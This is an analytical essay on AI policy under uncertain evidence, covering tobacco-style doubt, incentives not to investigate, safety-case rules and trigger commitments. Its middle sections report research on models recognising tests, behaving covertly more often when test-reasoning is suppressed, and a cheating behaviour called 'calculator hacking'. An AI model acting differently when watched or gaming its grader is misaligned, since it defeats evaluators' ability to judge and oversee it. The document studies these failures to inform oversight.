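The case for waiting covers only one side of the "evidence dilemma" mentioned at the start, because governments can act too late as well as too early, much as Collingridge found with older technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the dilemma to gaps in the science and to information that companies have and others lack. It adds that slow public institutions and competition between companies make the dilemma worse. The report recommends no particular policy.

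#### Who controls the evidence

The dilemma is harder if evidence doesn't accumulate by itself while governments wait. Casper and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the industry that governments might regulate produces much of the evidence and can profit from doubt.

Casper and colleagues' main precedent is tobacco. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues see the same pattern in the debates about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

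They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

Defenders of evidence-based policy have a good reply to the tobacco comparison. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people, as the US Surgeon General had said the year before, and the tobacco companies denied it. For many of the worst AI risks, good evidence doesn't exist yet, and a government that acts without it might easily restrict the wrong thing.

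The argument for waiting until the evidence matures is weaker when only the company can produce or see that evidence, because a government that waits is then partly waiting for the company to decide what to share. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal evaluations and monitoring. METR could ask the company questions, but most outsiders can't.

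#### Reasons not to look

If strict rules follow only from evidence of harm, a company can avoid them by not looking for that evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, an American case that Ford lost after discussing a risk in internal documents that the other side could obtain.

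The same incentive can arise under a company's own safety policy. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy required expensive safeguards, or even a pause, once a model reached certain capability levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic changed the policy partly because it gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached those levels.

Supporters of waiting can answer that governments should require the tests. That would help, but supporters who propose it concede part of the argument, because it would give companies a duty before anyone had shown that their models were harmful.

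#### The least understood systems

A new ability has no record of incidents, so a rule based on evidence of harm is most lenient when people understand the ability least. Casper and colleagues compare this with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the calculation used above for clean records, nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

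The other side can reply that regulators can't tell from ignorance alone which precautions to take. People can imagine an unlimited number of disasters, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. A regulator therefore needs some reason to worry about one imagined disaster more than another. Even without a past disaster, a plausible route to harm and a clear trend in the relevant ability would be enough to justify an investigation, and perhaps a temporary restriction.

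#### Harm that comes only once

Waiting for evidence of harm works best when the first cases are small. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, the first convincing evidence might be the pandemic itself, so people could only act in time by acting on a prediction. Casper and colleagues quote two historians of science who describe how early research predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and how that prediction led people to look for it.

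Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient who dies waiting for a drug that AI would have helped discover. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest when a short delay would produce much better evidence, and weaker when a reviewer does not know what evidence would settle the matter and would hold the model back indefinitely.

A recital in the European Commission's Code of Practice gives the precautionary principle an important role when data are still too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment of a systemic risk. Signatories should therefore extrapolate from current trends in adoption and development when they identify risks. A company can't leave a risk off its list merely because present models have never caused that kind of harm.

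However, the recital doesn't require a company to stop whenever the data are poor. The company could list a risk, note that little is known about it, and still judge it acceptable. The recital is quite clear about which risks a company should look for, but gives much less guidance on whether to accept them.

### Does the evidence mature at all?

Both proposals assume that evidence improves with time, which is doubtful for some kinds of evidence. Developers expect to know more about a model at release than halfway through training, and governments expect to learn from experience.

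*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out three conditions a test must meet to predict how a model will behave in real use. The test must be large enough to detect differences that matter, its inputs must resemble those the model will receive in use, and passing must be a sign that the model is safe, not just that it has learned to pass. Running more tests can meet the first condition but doesn't necessarily help with the other two.

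#### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which was which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models each did better than the same company's older ones.

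Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. This complicates a schedule that relies on the latest tests being the best, because the finished model, which people will use, may also be the most likely to notice that it is being tested.

It is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study which found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both findings can be right, because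 a model might recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

Models' ability to recognise tests matters most when reviewers treat a long series of passes as mature evidence. Suppose 10% of models would behave harmfully in use, and each test independently catches 30% of these. A model that passes ten tests then has about a 0.3% chance of being harmful. Now suppose 40% of the harmful models recognise every test and behave well throughout. The chance that a model is harmful after ten passes is then about 4.4%, and ten more passes would lower it only to 4.3%.

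#### Better predictions of ordinary behaviour

Williams and colleagues show that some evidence can improve a great deal. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off just before a reply. The new model wrote the reply, and an automated grader checked it for misbehaviour. This method was right 92% of the time on the comparison where the usual test was right 54% of the time. The new model also suspected a test about as often in these conversations as in real use, and much less often than in ordinary tests.

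The method still made large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking" 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in the tools available to the model. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, although they did better on behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

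These errors seem fixable. Rare harms are a harder problem, because the researchers expected to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 cases. Conversations with an older model also reveal little about what people will attempt with a much more capable one.

#### Studies that finish too late

Evidence about a model can also become outdated before anyone finishes collecting it. Anthropic found that its biology studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results arrived. If a laboratory trial takes nine months and a developer releases a new model every three, the results describe a model three generations old. Evidence that the old model was dangerous would still be useful, since its successors probably are too, but reviewers could infer much less about the current model from evidence that the old one was safe.

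Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a model with a fixed computing allowance runs out first on the longest tasks, so a test with a small allowance can understate what the model can do. The evidence may therefore be least mature for the most capable models, even though evaluators have more experience than ever.

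Evidence matures for common, visible faults that change little from one model to the next. It matures slowly or not at all for rare harms, new abilities and models that behave differently when tested. For these risks, a government that waits for good evidence of harm may never act, or may act only after a disaster, while a reviewer who demands mature proof of safety may never approve anything. Stronger security and limits on what a model can access are more useful in these cases than another round of the same tests, because they reduce the harm even if the reviewer has misjudged the model.

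### Rules that don't reward ignorance

An example with invented numbers shows how a rule can affect a company's willingness to investigate. A thorough study of a model costs 2, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance the study will find a serious danger. Safeguards against this danger cost 50, including the delay and lost sales. The table gives the company's expected cost under two rules.

| Rule | Without the study | With the study |
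|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if someone finds the danger | 0 | 2 + 20% of 50 = 12 |
| Safeguards unless the study rules the danger out | 50 | 2 + 20% of 50 = 12 |

The study saves the company 38 if safeguards are the default, but costs it 12 and saves it nothing if safeguards are required only after someone finds the danger. A company that cared about the harm itself might do the study in either case, but a rule shouldn't depend on companies caring.

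#### Strict until the evidence allows less

The Code of Practice contains a mild version of default strictness. Under one recital, companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods to manage systemic risk, unless they can conclusively rule the risk out with a less advanced method. Anthropic followed similar logic when it kept its biology safeguards while the evidence was ambiguous.

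The company might run the study without looking very hard for danger. If the study in the example missed half of the dangerous models, the company's expected cost would fall from 12 to 7, so it would prefer the worse study. It might also repeat the study until it got a favourable answer, as a drug company could by repeatedly checking its trial against the same threshold. The regulator or an independent evaluator should therefore approve the study's method beforehand and see every result.

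A strict default can also become permanent. If nobody can say what evidence would be good enough, the company has no reason to look for it, and users keep putting up with safeguards that may be unnecessary. The regulator should state in advance what would justify relaxing the rule. The relaxation should also lapse if the model gains abilities or tools that the supporting study didn't cover, much as Lavin and colleagues send a changed system back to an earlier level.

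This approach makes most sense when a mistake would be severe and the default safeguards impose fairly little burden. Blocking a narrow class of questions about dangerous viruses meets both conditions. Banning every model until its developer proves that it can never cause harm would be much harder to justify.

#### Duties to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it makes process rules more urgent.

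They propose 15 objectives of this kind. Developers would have to register frontier models with the government, even those they don't plan to release. They would also assess risks, have outsiders do the same, document their computing power and shutdown procedures, and report incidents. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, which would discourage it from writing as little as possible. By their count, the EU fully met nine of the 15 in February 2025, while the UK and the United States each met one. California and New York have since adopted some of these duties.

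People on both sides want registration, testing and incident reports, so they disagree mostly about whether a review should be able to stop a release. That power would make the review a substantive rule rather than a process rule that ends with a report.

Critics object that the duties would be a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers had already promised to carry out the most demanding duties. If the information did persuade a government to go further, they argue, that would be evidence-based policy working as intended. They seem right about the stricter rules but are a little too relaxed about the burden, since an independent assessment of a frontier model can take weeks of expert work, though a compute threshold would again spare most small developers.

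The main weakness of a duty to investigate is that a company can produce a lot of evidence that doesn't answer the question. A hundred pages of benchmark results reveal little about misuse if the model recognised the tests. The duty should specify the question, such as whether novices can do more with the model than without it, and require the company to explain why its method can answer that question.

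#### Commitments with a trigger

A company or government can also agree in advance how it will respond to a particular finding. People who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea with METR in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim was to make companies prepare. A company that states in its policy that a capability is unsafe without certain protections has a strong reason to get them ready.

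This partly worked. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biology and to apply stricter safeguards from May 2025. But it found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, and turned some of its stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a separate section of such recommendations.

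GovAI was at first rather negative about the change, but came to think it better for a company to be honest than to leave in place a commitment it wouldn't follow. It still worries that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The episode suggests that a voluntary trigger is least reliable when the required response is most burdensome, because the company can rewrite the commitment as its models approach the threshold. A law would be harder to rewrite, and would address one of Anthropic's main concerns by also binding competitors.

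A law would still have to cover cases where nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Many triggers allow only two findings, that it has or that it hasn't. The regulator could set a date for resolving the question and require the safeguards if it is still open then, so that the company would gain nothing from an inconclusive study.

In the biology example, this would mean applying the safeguards while the laboratory trial runs and keeping them if the results are ambiguous. They could be removed if the trial clearly showed that the model gives novices no meaningful help, but only for models no more capable than the one tested.
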